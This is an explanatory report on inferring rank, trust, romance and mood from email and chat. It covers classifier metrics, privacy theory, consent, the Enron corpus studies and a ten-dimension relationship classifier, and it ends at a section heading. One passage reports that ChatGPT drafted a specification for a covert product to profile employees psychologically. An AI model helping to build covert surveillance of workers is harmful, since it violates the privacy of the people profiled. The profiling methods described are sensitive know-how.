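# Inferring relationships and emotions from private email and chat: methods, privacy risks and safeguards

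## What social inference from messages is, and when it invades privacy

Social inference means estimating relationships or emotions that the writers of messages did not state outright, such as who outranks whom, who trusts whom, who is in love or how someone feels. People do it whenever they read a letter. Software can now do it to email and chat in bulk, and the reasons given by organisations that run such software include detecting harassment, preventing suicide, meeting legal duties and pursuing commercial interests.

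In an invented exchange, Dana emails her colleague Martin at 22:47 on a Sunday. She says she is so sorry to chase and knows he is swamped, but asks if he could possibly look over the Harlow figures before Karen sees them. She says she would rather he found the mistakes. Martin agrees the next morning. He tells her to send the version without the comments and to stop apologising, and adds that she did this in March too.

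A reader would guess that Martin is senior to Dana, since she apologises and he gives instructions, and that she trusts him enough to admit her mistakes. The reader might also infer that Dana is anxious, that Karen seems to be someone to fear, and that Martin is either close enough to Dana to tease her or has lost patience with her. Neither of them wrote any of this down, and some of it may be false. For example, Dana could be Martin's boss and be apologising out of politeness.

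Some of the evidence here is in the words, and some is metadata, which is data about a message rather than its content: the sender, the recipient, the late hour, the overnight wait for an answer, and Karen's absence from the copy line. A longer run of messages would also show change over time. Martin's curt "fine" suggests the relationship has cooled if he used to reply within minutes and with jokes, but it means very little if he has always written that way.

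Metadata and changes in behavior can suggest a lot about a person, even without the text of their messages. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a case study of the surveillance work that the chatbot will help with, includes a request for a covert product to profile employees psychologically. ChatGPT drafted a specification that proposed estimating the likelihood of resignation from shrinking contact with other teams and an emptier calendar, stress from spikes in after-hours activity, and the likelihood of a formal complaint from signs of isolation in a person's communications. This was a specification, not a working product, and such signals are ambiguous. An employee who writes to fewer people may be planning a complaint or may just have a deadline.

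### How a classifier turns text into a label

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, usually with a confidence score. To build one for, say, "the writer defers to the recipient", developers collect messages and have people label each one. When labellers disagree, companies mostly settle it by majority vote, according to Engelmann and Nissenbaum's *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), so every item ends up with a single answer that is treated as correct. The developers then fit the program to one part of the labelled data (training), use another part to check it during development, and hold back the rest to estimate how well it will do on new text.

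The finished classifier gives each new message a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a yes. If Dana's email scores 0.80, the classifier labels her as deferring to Martin at a threshold of 0.79 but not at 0.81. A large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text, can answer the same question without labelled examples made for the task, but someone still has to decide how much certainty to require. Sentiment analysis is a simpler method that scores text as positive, negative or neutral. It might well mark Dana's email as negative because of "sorry" and "mistakes", and miss the trust in it.

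Researchers often report a classifier's quality as its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on any threshold, so it is a poor guide to what happens once a company picks one and starts flagging people. The useful figure for that is precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag. The rest are false positives, such as banter flagged as hostility. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among all the messages or people examined. If one message in ten thousand contains a real threat, even a small error rate on the other 9,999 can produce far more false alarms than real threats, so a classifier with an impressive AUC can still have poor precision.

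All of these figures compare the program's output with the labels, and the labels may be poor. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "conceptual overfitting" for developers forcing a complex thing to fit whatever data they have. One of their examples is a study that claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's social media photos. Their criticism does not fully apply to messages, because words are surely better evidence of trust or anger than colours are of depression. But if the labels came from annotators who have never met Dana and Martin, a high test score shows only that the program's output matches strangers' judgements of how trust appears in writing.

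### What inference adds to reading

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, the philosopher Mainz (2022) defends an "Inference Principle", which holds that whoever obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. On this view, someone who may legitimately read Dana's email may also draw any conclusion from it. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this implies his kidneys are failing. Tom infers that they are, although Smith would not want him to know. Mainz holds that Tom has done nothing wrong, because each step was innocent and to say otherwise would make a mere thought a violation of someone's rights.

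The example is persuasive partly because it involves only one man drawing one correct conclusion in his head. Software that scores messages, by contrast, produces inferred data, which is information about a person that is worked out from other data rather than supplied by that person. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her draft an email requesting sick leave. She has not described her role, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a language model can plausibly infer all three. If the system stores the result, it creates a new record that someone can search, sell or forward to the manager. Mainz extends the principle to machine learning, using the example of a data scientist who predicts a neighbour's vote from the neighbour's pickup truck. But the argument that thoughts are innocent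 is much weaker when applied to a stored score, and the right to draw a conclusion does not by itself include the right to share it.

Alice's record also includes information about the manager, who wrote none of the messages. Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, call this a tie-based dependency: an observer learns about a person through their relationships with others. Garcia measured the effect on a social network by predicting relationship status and sexual orientation from personal data and contact lists shared by the site's users. The predictions improved as the network grew and as users disclosed more of their contacts, and the two effects multiplied each other. A person's own discretion offers limited protection against such inferences. In the invented exchange, one sentence by Dana could give Karen a reputation for harshness, even though Karen wrote nothing.

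Inferences can also be wrong, and the person concerned often has no way to find out. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe big-data systems' inferences as non-intuitive and unverifiable. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and judged 77% of them accurate. About one in ten was both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the system recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant, who could object only because the researchers had displayed the inference.

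Time and money used to limit workplace surveillance, as Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues point out in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), and data-driven tools have removed most of that limit. A suspicious manager can read a few dozen emails in an afternoon, while a program can score every message from every employee, including the thousands that no human would have had a reason to open.

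People do not always mind such inferences. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues reacted with more curiosity than distress, and their average comfort with the inferences was about 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 found at least one that made them uncomfortable. But they were volunteers looking at their own chats with the supporting evidence attached, a far better position than Dana's. Their comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot's provider using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that would act on it.

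### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity would predict that drop from one recipient to the next. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist, set out this theory of privacy in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory starts from the idea that information should flow, and that privacy holds as long as the flow follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information.

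Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes an information flow by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law". Changing any one parameter can break the norm governing the flow, even if the other four stay the same.

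Suppose Dana's employer passes her email to a tool that scores mood and puts the result on her manager's dashboard. In the original flow, Dana was the sender, Martin was the recipient, the information was a request about some figures, and the principle was something like the ordinary discretion of colleagues. In the new flow, the employer is the sender, the recipients are a software vendor and a manager, the information is Dana's emotional state, and the principle is whatever the company's IT policy provides. Only the subject, Dana, is unchanged. On its face, this is a violation. A spam filter also processes every word of the email, but hardly anyone objects. It judges the message, tells no third person anything about Dana, and does something almost all email users want.

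The case is harder if the tool runs on the employer's own servers and the score goes to someone who could have opened the email anyway, because the employer can then claim that no information has gone anywhere new. Nissenbaum replies that the norms for raw data do not automatically apply to what someone derives from it. Customers may accept that a shop knows they bought vitamins but be appalled that it has inferred a pregnancy. Mainz holds that legitimate possession of the premises covers the conclusion, while Nissenbaum holds that each type of information has its own norms, however the recipient obtained it. She has also become more receptive to a proposal by her collaborator Anupam Datta to add a parameter for use, which would directly cover the in-house mood score.

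A new practice that appears to violate an old norm may still be acceptable, since it may be better than that norm. Nissenbaum therefore weighs the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values, then the purposes of the context itself. In her medical example, patients who fear leaks lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, Dana might keep the Harlow mistakes to herself at work if a worried email would count against her on a dashboard. An employer could answer that spotting an overloaded employee early is good for her and for the firm.

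Contextual integrity isn't enough to decide between these, because people disagree about what a workplace is for, and Nissenbaum grants that purposes are often the most disputed part of any context. She also grants that critics may see entrenched norms, which her theory favours at the outset, as the preferences of the powerful. That worry has some force here, because the custom that an employer may inspect anything on its machines is itself fairly entrenched.

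### Consent, and who can give it

Consent is one of the possible transmission principles, so it seems to offer a way to avoid invading privacy, but it must be real. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, lists the conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). A person must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and by an unambiguous statement or act, and must be able to withdraw it. Chowdhary and colleagues use a more demanding list that the health organisation Planned Parenthood devised for sexual consent, under which agreement should also be enthusiastic.

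Inference makes it difficult for consent to be informed. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that notifying people and asking them to agree falsely assumes they can understand all the relevant facts at that moment. Smith knew what he had told Tom but not what could be inferred from it. Similarly, an employee who agrees to "analysis of communications" does not know what could be inferred from the emails she has yet to write.

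An employee can also hardly refuse. The European Data Protection Board considers employees' consent unlikely to be free in most cases, because they depend on their employer. Chowdhary and colleagues used six focus groups with 15 participants to explore how workers experience this dependence. They described an imaginary wellbeing app, Amellio, that would collect data from a work device and a wearable sensor. The app was optional but managers encouraged its use, and participants doubted that workers would be free to decline. When the researchers suggested a conversation in which workers could raise worries with their manager, a participant who had been a union organiser compared it to "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another would have kept quiet for fear that the app would reveal their autism.

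The sample was small, and the researchers had sought out people with experience of unequal power, so sceptics may be over-represented. At least one participant thought an offer made to every employee would be fine. But the obstacle participants described does not depend on how many workers feel it strongly. The person asking for consent also controls the worker's salary, and a better-designed consent form does not change that.

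Even if Dana consented freely, her consent would cover only her. Her inbox contains Martin's replies, and her own emails reveal things about Martin and Karen even if the tool skips what they wrote. A tool might be able to separate one person's mood score from another's, at least roughly, but it can't do the same for a relationship. "Dana trusts Martin" or "Martin is losing patience with Dana" is a fact about two people, and one of them cannot waive the other's interest in it. A team of ten could perhaps all agree to take part, but an ordinary work inbox also receives mail from customers, job applicants, former colleagues and family members, and the employer has no practical opportunity to ask them.

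## The Enron emails: detecting who outranks whom

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. In March 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity and gas markets, published the mailboxes of about 150 Enron employees online. Researchers soon adopted them as their standard sample of real work email, and the main studies on detecting who outranks whom all use them.

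FERC was investigating whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western states in 2000 and 2001. In its *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003), the commission argued that the public should be able to see the record behind its decisions. Three respondents objected to publishing personal information about employees, including private conversations on tapes of trading calls. The commission called those conversations "unfortunate" but ruled that the public's need for the full record came first, and that redacting it would take too long. It gave companies three days to send in copies with items such as social security numbers blacked out. One company did so, but Enron did not.

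According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), FERC posted more than 1.6 million emails, which included lunch plans, bank records and flirtations that revealed at least one extramarital affair. Most of the people mentioned had done nothing wrong. Vincent Kaminski, a managing director who had repeatedly warned about practices at the company, said he was most disturbed to see his exchanges about personnel complaints and job candidates become public, which also upset one of the candidates.

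Two days after the release, Enron asked FERC to take material down. Worried employees also called the regulator's hotline. On 7 April FERC temporarily removed the emails, and a federal appeals court ordered it to do so the same day. FERC then invited anyone whose personal information was in the emails to request its permanent removal, but warned in the Federal Register (2003) that "generalized comments or concerns" would not be enough. The notice appeared on 14 April, three days before the deadline.

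Companies and individuals asked FERC to remove 124,697 separate documents, which its staff spent most of a year reviewing. The figures in FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) show that it decided to withhold 29,085 of them, a little under a quarter, before any changes on rehearing. The rest went back online. The last batch withheld included home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam.

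The clean-up missed a lot of personal information. *The Enron Corpus* (Noever, 2020) reports 50,000 previously unreported pieces of personally identifiable information. According to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*, the electronic-discovery organisation EDRM no longer provides two of its three improved versions of the emails because they still contained personal information. FERC's website still links to a searchable database of the emails.

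### Whose consent nobody sought

Before the release, FERC asked for comments only from the companies and individuals that had submitted information to it. Enron, which had submitted the emails, did not reply. Its employees got a chance to object after the release. People outside the company were in a worse position, since they would first have had to realise that an old message to someone at Enron was now public.

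In *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy*, Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012) identified 93,421 different people in their version of the corpus, although the mailboxes belonged to only 158. The others included colleagues, relatives and employees of other firms. Some people appear in the emails without having sent or received any. Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, found that 14.7% of the emails contain information about someone who is not among the recipients (Georgia Tech, 2012).

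The researchers who turned this material into a corpus were building software assistants for a project with US defence funding. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000, and others removed duplicates, attachments and some private emails. *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) reports 619,446 messages before cleaning. The version Carnegie Mellon University distributed leaves out attachments and some messages deleted at the request of affected employees (Library of Congress, 2015).

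Researchers defend using the Enron corpus mainly on the grounds that nothing else like it exists. Owen Rambow, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told MIT Technology Review that without it, only people with access to big corporate or government servers could study business email, which would probably exclude most social scientists and linguists. A shared corpus also lets researchers check one another's results. William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon compared it to yeast, which biologists keep using because they understand it so well. The research has also produced useful tools, such as software that reminds people of messages they have forgotten to answer.

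Other researchers at the time were also studying email without consent, but with more protection. *The E-Mail Petri Dish Grows* (Charny, 2006) describes a Columbia study of some 14 million emails among 43,000 people who never knew about it. The researchers saw times and coded identities, but no names, subject lines or text, and the university's ethics board did not require consent because it judged that nobody was identifiable. That reasoning can't apply to the Enron emails, which include names and text. The linguist Will Styler made a version that omits senders and recipients, and he asks its users to keep in mind the privacy of people who had no part in the wrongdoing. His version is fine for studying language in general, but it doesn't work for detecting rank, which requires knowing who wrote to whom.

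Mainz's Inference Principle would permit this research because the emails are lawfully public. Contextual integrity is less permissive, because FERC published the emails to help people understand energy prices, which have little to do with office hierarchies. Still, a finding that subordinates hedge more than managers exposes no particular person. The larger harm probably comes from the continued circulation of the raw emails, which the research has helped keep in demand.

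### From job titles to labels

The labels for a classifier of rank can come from job titles instead of human judgement. In *Extracting Social Power Relationships from Natural Language*, Bramsen, Patel and colleagues (2011) took theirs from lists of Enron employees' positions. They called a message to someone with more authority "UpSpeak" and a message to someone with less "DownSpeak", and applied simple rules, such as treating anything an ordinary employee writes to a chief executive as UpSpeak. Some labels are wrong because the rules don't account for promotions or for secretaries who write on behalf of their bosses.

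The team started with 245,000 usable emails but kept only a small part of them. They dropped messages to several people at once and messages to anyone whose job they did not know. Because short samples proved harder to classify, they pooled everything one person had written to another and kept only the pairs with at least 500 words, which left 142 pairs.

Next the team turned the text into numerical features, each the relative frequency of a word, a phrase or a grammatical pattern. For example, the sentence "Please bring the report to our next weekly meeting." has nine pairs of neighbouring words if the full stop counts as a word. One pair, "please bring", fits the pattern "please" followed by a verb, so the feature for that pattern has the value 1/9. The team kept phrases and patterns that were at least 1.5 times as frequent in one direction as in the other. Most were too rare to be much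 use alone, so the team grouped 106 of them into eight combined features. Grouping these 106 raised accuracy on a balanced test from 60.5% to 78.1%.

As one would expect, "if you" suggests that the recipient outranks the sender, as in "Let me know if you need anything", and "give me" suggests the reverse, as in "Read this over and give me a call." It is harder to explain why "I'll" and "we'll" suggest a higher-ranking recipient, and "this is" and "that is" a lower-ranking one.

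The team trained a support vector machine on these features, a model that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. They tested it on people whose emails were not in the training data, because learning the habits of individuals could have inflated its score.

The 78.1% figure comes from a test that weighted the two directions equally, so guessing would give 50%. In the actual test data, 74% of the pairs were UpSpeak, so a program that always answered "UpSpeak" would have scored 74%. The classifier scored 77.2%, a difference of about two pairs in a test set of roughly 57. The classifier did learn something, since a program that always answers "UpSpeak" never identifies a boss, but its result is much less impressive on the mix of messages that Enron's staff actually sent. When Bramsen and colleagues added messages between equals as a third category, accuracy fell to 44.4%,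 against 33% for guessing.

### Gilbert's phrases and the single thread

In *Phrases That Signal Workplace Hierarchy* (2012), Gilbert looked for individual phrases that distinguish messages sent up the hierarchy from the rest. He labelled a message as upward only if every recipient outranked the sender. According to the data-journalism site Priceonomics, he discarded any phrase that occurred fewer than ten times or came from fewer than three people, to avoid learning one person's catchphrases. He also removed phrases specific to the company or its industry.

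Georgia Tech's *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012) lists "the ability to", "I took", "are available", "kitchen" and "thought you would" as the five phrases that most strongly suggested an email was going upward, to a superior. The five at the other end were "have you been", "you gave", "we are in", "title" and "need in". The university called this second list downward, but Gilbert's comparison group also contained messages to equals, so "have you been" is evidence only that the recipient is not the sender's superior.

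Gilbert explained some of these in NPR's *Researcher Decodes Workplace Rank From Emails*. "Thought you would" is a hedge, and "have you been" often comes from a manager checking on progress. "Weekend" suggests an email to a superior because subordinates tell their bosses that they are free to work then. These explanations are plausible, but Gilbert made them after seeing the list, and none of them fits "kitchen". A classifier of this kind would probably label Dana's email to Martin as upward because of its apologies and its "could possibly", even if Dana were the boss.

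Both methods pool or compare large amounts of mail. In 2014, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Rambow developed a system that needs only one email thread, meaning a message and the replies to it. *How Powerful are You?* (Prabhakaran, Saltzman and Rambow, 2016) reports its results. The system had far more to learn from, with 15,058 pairs of people who had interacted in a thread and of whom one outranked the other. Always naming the first person as the superior would be right 52.5% of the time. Wording helped the system more than the structure of the thread did. It reached 70.7% using only words and parts of speech, and 61.5% using only structure, such as who wrote when and how much. The best combination reached 73.0%, which still gets the direction wrong for more than one pair in four.

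### Counting contacts without reading anything

Agarwal and colleagues found that a much cruder method does better. They counted how many people each employee had exchanged email with, and predicted that the person with more contacts in a pair was the superior. To test this, they used organisation charts from the emails' attachments to work out the ranks of 1,518 employees. This gave 13,724 pairs in which one person stood above the other, directly or through several layers of management. The prediction was right for 83.88% of the pairs.

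The contact count was more accurate even for the roughly 2,600 pairs who had written to each other. It was right 87.58% of the time, compared with 82.37% for a classifier using Gilbert's phrases. The other 80% of pairs had exchanged no messages, so predictions based on wording could only be guesses.

The way investigators collected the emails inflates these figures. They took the mailboxes of people likely to hold relevant evidence, who tended to be senior. Those people also have the most recorded contacts because their mailboxes are complete. Where only one person in a pair had a complete mailbox, counting contacts identified the higher-ranking person 93.75% of the time. Where both did, it was right 79.31% of the time, on just 440 pairs. The second figure is fairer, and it is still high for a method that doesn't involve reading the emails. Both this method and the 2014 system also start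 from pairs in which one person outranks the other. Neither can pick out those pairs from the many colleagues who have no such relation.

Emails that mention a person can also help reveal their rank. If Ana writes to Ben about Carla, Ana knows of Carla, even if no email between Ana and Carla survives. A project funded by the US National Science Foundation built a network from such mentions and found that it predicted the hierarchy better than either the network of emails or the language alone, according to a grant summary on Grantome. Carla's place in the company can thus be inferred from emails she neither wrote nor received, an example of what Barocas and Levy call a tie-based dependency.

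### Formal rank and situational power

All of these studies treat the organisation chart as the correct record of who has power over whom. Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab (2012), in *Who's (Really) the Boss?*, argue that rank is only one kind of power. Another is situational power, which a person has if they can direct or approve someone else's actions in a particular task, whatever their rank. For example, an employee in human resources has situational power over an office manager on personnel policy, but not on who gets which office.

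An annotator read 122 Enron threads and marked 107 people who seemed to have situational power. Only 12 of them formally outranked anyone else in the thread. Of the 113 people who did outrank someone in their thread, those 12 were the only ones the annotator marked. Part of the gap may be due to silence, since the average thread had more than eight participants and fewer than two of them wrote anything. A manager who is only copied on a thread has little opportunity to seem powerful. Even so, the two kinds of power overlap so little that a program trained on job titles can't be assumed to detect who is giving directions.

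Readers also disagree about situational power. In one thread, a man asks a colleague to let him know if he has time to review some gas inventories. Within half an hour the colleague passes the task to a third person, writing "Pls review and let's discuss asap." The original annotator took the first message as an assignment because the recipient had acted on it so quickly. Two later annotators took it as a request that a peer might make. Working independently on 47 threads, those two found 19 and 13 powerful people, with 8 in common. Their agreement was 0.472 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers think this scale is somewhat unfair to the annotators, who never considered each silent recipient separately, but the researchers also found many threads for which both readings were reasonable.

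The structure of a conversation gave clues about power that its vocabulary did not. People with situational power started the thread more often (68% of the time, against 48% for other writers) and wrote more words. They also made more requests for action and more "overt displays of power", the researchers' term for phrasings that leave the other person little room to refuse. For example, "I need your report by Friday" is an overt display of power, but "Could you please try to send your report by Friday?" is not. Writers with situational power averaged 0.78 such displays per thread, compared with 0.14 for other writers.

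Prabhakaran and colleagues then trained a classifier to find the powerful writers. They scored it by F-measure, which combines precision and recall (the share of real cases found) into a score out of 100. Answering "yes" for everyone would score 53.6, and single words alone scored 55.2. Overt displays together with the pattern of requests and replies scored 64.4, with a precision of 59.4%, so the annotator had not considered about four in ten of the people it picked out to be powerful. Humans had also marked the displays, requests and replies by hand. A fully automatic system would have to detect them, which would introduce more mistakes.

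A program that relies on blunt phrasing could also overlook female managers more often than male ones. Priceonomics describes a further analysis of the Enron emails in which male superiors used more overt displays of power than male subordinates did. Among women, the difference was not statistically significant.

### What the researchers wanted it for

Inferring rank is more useful to outsiders than to an employer, who already has an organisation chart, and some of the researchers had outside users in mind. Bramsen and colleagues wrote that their method could "greatly aid analysts doing national intelligence work". The US Army funded their study, with an officer of its Intelligence and Security Command as sponsor. The summary of the National Science Foundation project lists law enforcement and intelligence among the likely users, for "discovering leadership". Investigators of a criminal network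 have obvious reasons to want to know who leads it. But an analyst with intercepted emails and no chart has no easy way to notice a mistake, and could take someone who merely organises the meetings for the leader.

Gilbert himself suggested gentler uses. An email program might hold a subordinate's late-evening message until morning but deliver the boss's right away. He also thought a company could map its informal power, such as the influence of a chief executive's assistant. The employer would then learn something not shown on its organization chart, and the staff would have little chance to find out what it had concluded about them.

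Prabhakaran, Saltzman and Rambow put their system into gSPIN, a Gmail browser extension that shows users who seems to hold power in a thread. Once the user gives permission, a remote server fetches the whole thread, including what the other people wrote, without asking them. The researchers also planned a version that would check a user's own drafts for unintended commands. The user's consent seems to cover that use much better, at least for a new message that quotes nobody else.

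### Whether the findings hold outside Enron

Because Enron was not a typical employer, Gilbert discarded every email sent after 1 May 2001, several months before the formal investigation began and around the time executives started selling their shares. He argued that until then the staff had probably behaved like those of any other large company. This is a reasonable precaution against the effects of the collapse, but the remaining emails still come from a Texan energy trader around 2000, where people had no smartphones or workplace chat. For example, "voicemail" was one of the words that suggested an email was going to a superior, and it may be a weaker signal now.

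Another problem is the small samples. Bramsen and colleagues had 142 pairs, Gilbert had the ranks of only 132 people, and most of the work on situational power relied on one annotator's judgments. The 2014 system had much more data, but it also came from Enron.

Repeated studies have added little evidence that these methods work outside Enron, because researchers keep using the same mailboxes. In *Using Stylistic Features for Social Power Modeling*, Cotterill separated upward from downward messages with a small set of style features, and used Enron so that she could compare her results with earlier ones. Others have traced ten kinds of social relationship through the company's fall, and the software firm KeenCorp has run its workplace index on the emails. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to online forums, but they did not test it there. They mention a study by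 Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, who examined how far people adopt each other's language in Wikipedia discussions and US Supreme Court hearings. That study links power to language in other settings, but it uses a different measure, so it can't show that a classifier trained at Enron would work in a hospital or a school.

A second corpus of this kind is unlikely. Craig Ball, a lawyer who worked as a forensic examiner for plaintiffs in the Enron litigation, argues in *Still on Dial-Up* (2025) that modern privacy law and cautious litigants have made another such release virtually impossible. He considers one alternative, the Avocado Research Email Collection, too old, costly and restricted for general use. He teaches with emails stolen from the political adviser John Podesta and then published, and admits that this is ethically fraught. A company could test a rank classifier on its own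 mail, but outsiders would have to trust the result.

A large language model could attempt the task without any labelled pairs, so the shortage of training data would not matter, but the model would still need a fair test. The Enron emails would be a poor choice for that test because they have been online since 2003, along with lists of the employees' job titles, and both may well have been in the model's training data. A correct answer about who outranked whom could then come partly from memorised information.

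## A classifier for ten kinds of social relationship

The studies of rank at Enron all looked for power. In *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (2020), Choi, Aiello and colleagues looked for power and nine other qualities: knowledge, status, trust, support, romance, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. They trained a classifier for each quality on Reddit comments, then tried all ten on tweets, film scripts and the Enron emails. Anyone can now download the classifiers, and researchers have since run them on millions of messages.

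### Where the ten dimensions come from

Social network researchers had mostly described relationships by their strength, often measured by how frequently two people are in contact. But ties to a parent and a partner can be equally strong and still have little in common. In *Coloring in the Links*, Deri, Rappaz and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for a short list of qualities that would describe most relationships. They searched the sociology and social psychology literature, asked five outside experts what they had missed, and settled on 19 influential works covering eight qualities.

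They also asked 100 people on a crowdwork site for single words that described their relationships. This produced 220 different words, and another 100 people rated how well each word described relationships in general. The researchers then grouped words with similar ratings. The groups included five of the eight qualities: support, trust, romance, power and respect (which the 2020 paper calls status). They also included fun and conflict, which the literature had not treated as separate qualities, so the team added these two, making ten.

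Similarity, identity and knowledge came only from the literature. Deri and colleagues thought people found these three hardest to put into words, which is a problem for a program meant to detect them from text. The list may also be less universal because 81% of the participants were white and all of them lived in Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States.

### Labelling 8,691 sentences

To train the classifiers, Choi and colleagues took 7,855 sentences from Reddit, 400 from films and 436 from Enron emails. Each sentence was between 6 and 20 words long and contained a word such as "I" or "you". Three crowdworkers read each sentence along with the sentences around it and ticked every dimension they thought it expressed. They earned five cents a sentence and spent about 20 seconds on each.

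The annotators' agreement was 0.45 on the usual scale from chance (0) to perfect (1). The team calculated this from test sentences that all the annotators had rated. These were variations on the examples in the instructions, and the team had already discarded the work of anyone who got 40% or more of them wrong, so agreement on ordinary sentences may well have been lower.

A dimension counted as present if at least two of the three annotators marked it. In 41% of the sentences, no dimension met this threshold. The researchers looked through a sample of these and found mostly opinions and trivia, such as "My chinchilla attacks the vacuum the same way your rabbit attacks the broom." They concluded that a good part of conversation is generic chatter with no clear social meaning. The Enron sentences were easier to label, and only 22% had no dimension.

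### Ten separate yes-or-no models

One sentence can express several dimensions at once. For example, a film character who thanks a "sir" for the chance to work expresses status, trust and support. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to detect each dimension.

For the romance model, the positive examples were sentences that two or three annotators had marked as romantic, and the negative examples were sentences that none had. Sentences with one vote were in neither group. This gives the model clearer examples to learn from, but it also leaves out of the test the doubtful cases, which are common in real mailboxes.

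Every dimension had fewer positive examples than negative ones, so a model could have done well in training by nearly always answering no. To prevent this, the team copied randomly chosen positive examples until the two groups were equal in size, and did the same in the test data. Copying doesn't inflate the AUC, which compares a random positive with a random negative, but the test therefore doesn't measure precision at the rates at which the dimensions really occur.

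The team compared four methods. The crudest measured how close a sentence's words were in meaning to a list of keywords, and it did worst overall. A set of decision trees used 343 hand-picked features, such as politeness markers, readability scores and counts of emotional words. Two neural networks, an LSTM and BERT, did best on nearly everything. The LSTM processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, while BERT processes all the words together and had already learned general patterns of English from books and Wikipedia.

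| Dimension | What the sentence expresses | AUC, LSTM | AUC, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Exchanging ideas or information | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Power | Control over what another person does or what happens to them | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Status | Appreciation, gratitude or admiration | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on someone's actions or judgement | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Support | Emotional or practical help, or companionship | 0.83 | 0.85 |
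| Romance | Sentimental or sexual intimacy | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Similarity | Shared interests, motives or outlook | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Identity | Belonging to the same group | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Fun | Leisure, laughter and joy | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Conflict | Contrasting or diverging views | 0.86 | 0.91 |

These figures are for Reddit sentences, and their meaning depends on how each category is defined. "Conflict", for example, includes simple disagreement, so a high score does not necessarily mean that two people are on bad terms.

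Romance and fun had the highest scores even though the team had few examples of either. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of words people use to express them. Decision trees that used only one set of ready-made word lists reached 0.97 on romance. The romance model is therefore very good at finding sentences that sound romantic, but such sentences are an imperfect sign of a romance. Two colleagues hiding an affair would presumably avoid them at work, while someone who would "love" to see a draft uses one of the words the trees relied on.

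### From sentences to relationships

Choi and colleagues tested whether the models could describe whole relationships, not just sentences, using data from an online game that Deri and colleagues had built. Players logged in with a Twitter account, saw ten of the people they followed, and picked up to three of the ten dimensions to describe each relationship. The English-language data covered 1,772 relationships.

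The researchers ran the LSTM models on every mention, reply and retweet between the two people and labelled the relationship with the most frequent dimension. They then compared that label with the player's first pick. Accuracy rose with the number of messages and levelled off at about 20, so they reported results only for pairs with at least 20 exchanges. The AUC was above 0.8 for conflict and status, and above 0.7 for power, support and romance.

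This is the paper's best evidence that the models pick up something about relationships, because the labels came from a person in the relationship rather than a stranger. The models were less accurate for relationships than for sentences, with the score for romance falling from 0.98 to between 0.7 and 0.8. The test was also fairly easy, because the game favoured the players' closest contacts. The 1,772 pairs averaged only about 19 exchanges each, so the threshold of 20 must have excluded many of them, and the results for rarely chosen dimensions may depend on few pairs.

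The players had agreed to the data collection, but the game also gathered tweets sent to them by the people they described, who had not agreed.

In *A Computational Analysis on the Role of Social Relationships in Online Communication*, Choi (2023) later ran the BERT versions on tweets between friends, couples, relatives, colleagues, and fans and celebrities, with 10,000 pairs of each kind. On average, couples used the most romantic language and colleagues expressed the least conflict. But when Choi plotted the pairs by their ten scores, friends, couples and relatives overlapped across most of the plot, so the average differences may be little help in identifying the relationship between two particular people.

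Choi and colleagues acknowledge several reasons for the models' mistakes. The models ignore direction, so a "support" label doesn't distinguish offering help from acknowledging it, and a "power" label, unlike the Enron classifiers, doesn't identify who has the power. The models also fail to detect sarcasm, and they score each sentence without the surrounding ones, which the annotators could see. The training sentences came from Reddit users in the United States, and the researchers did not test the tool on offline conversation.

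### Enron, week by week

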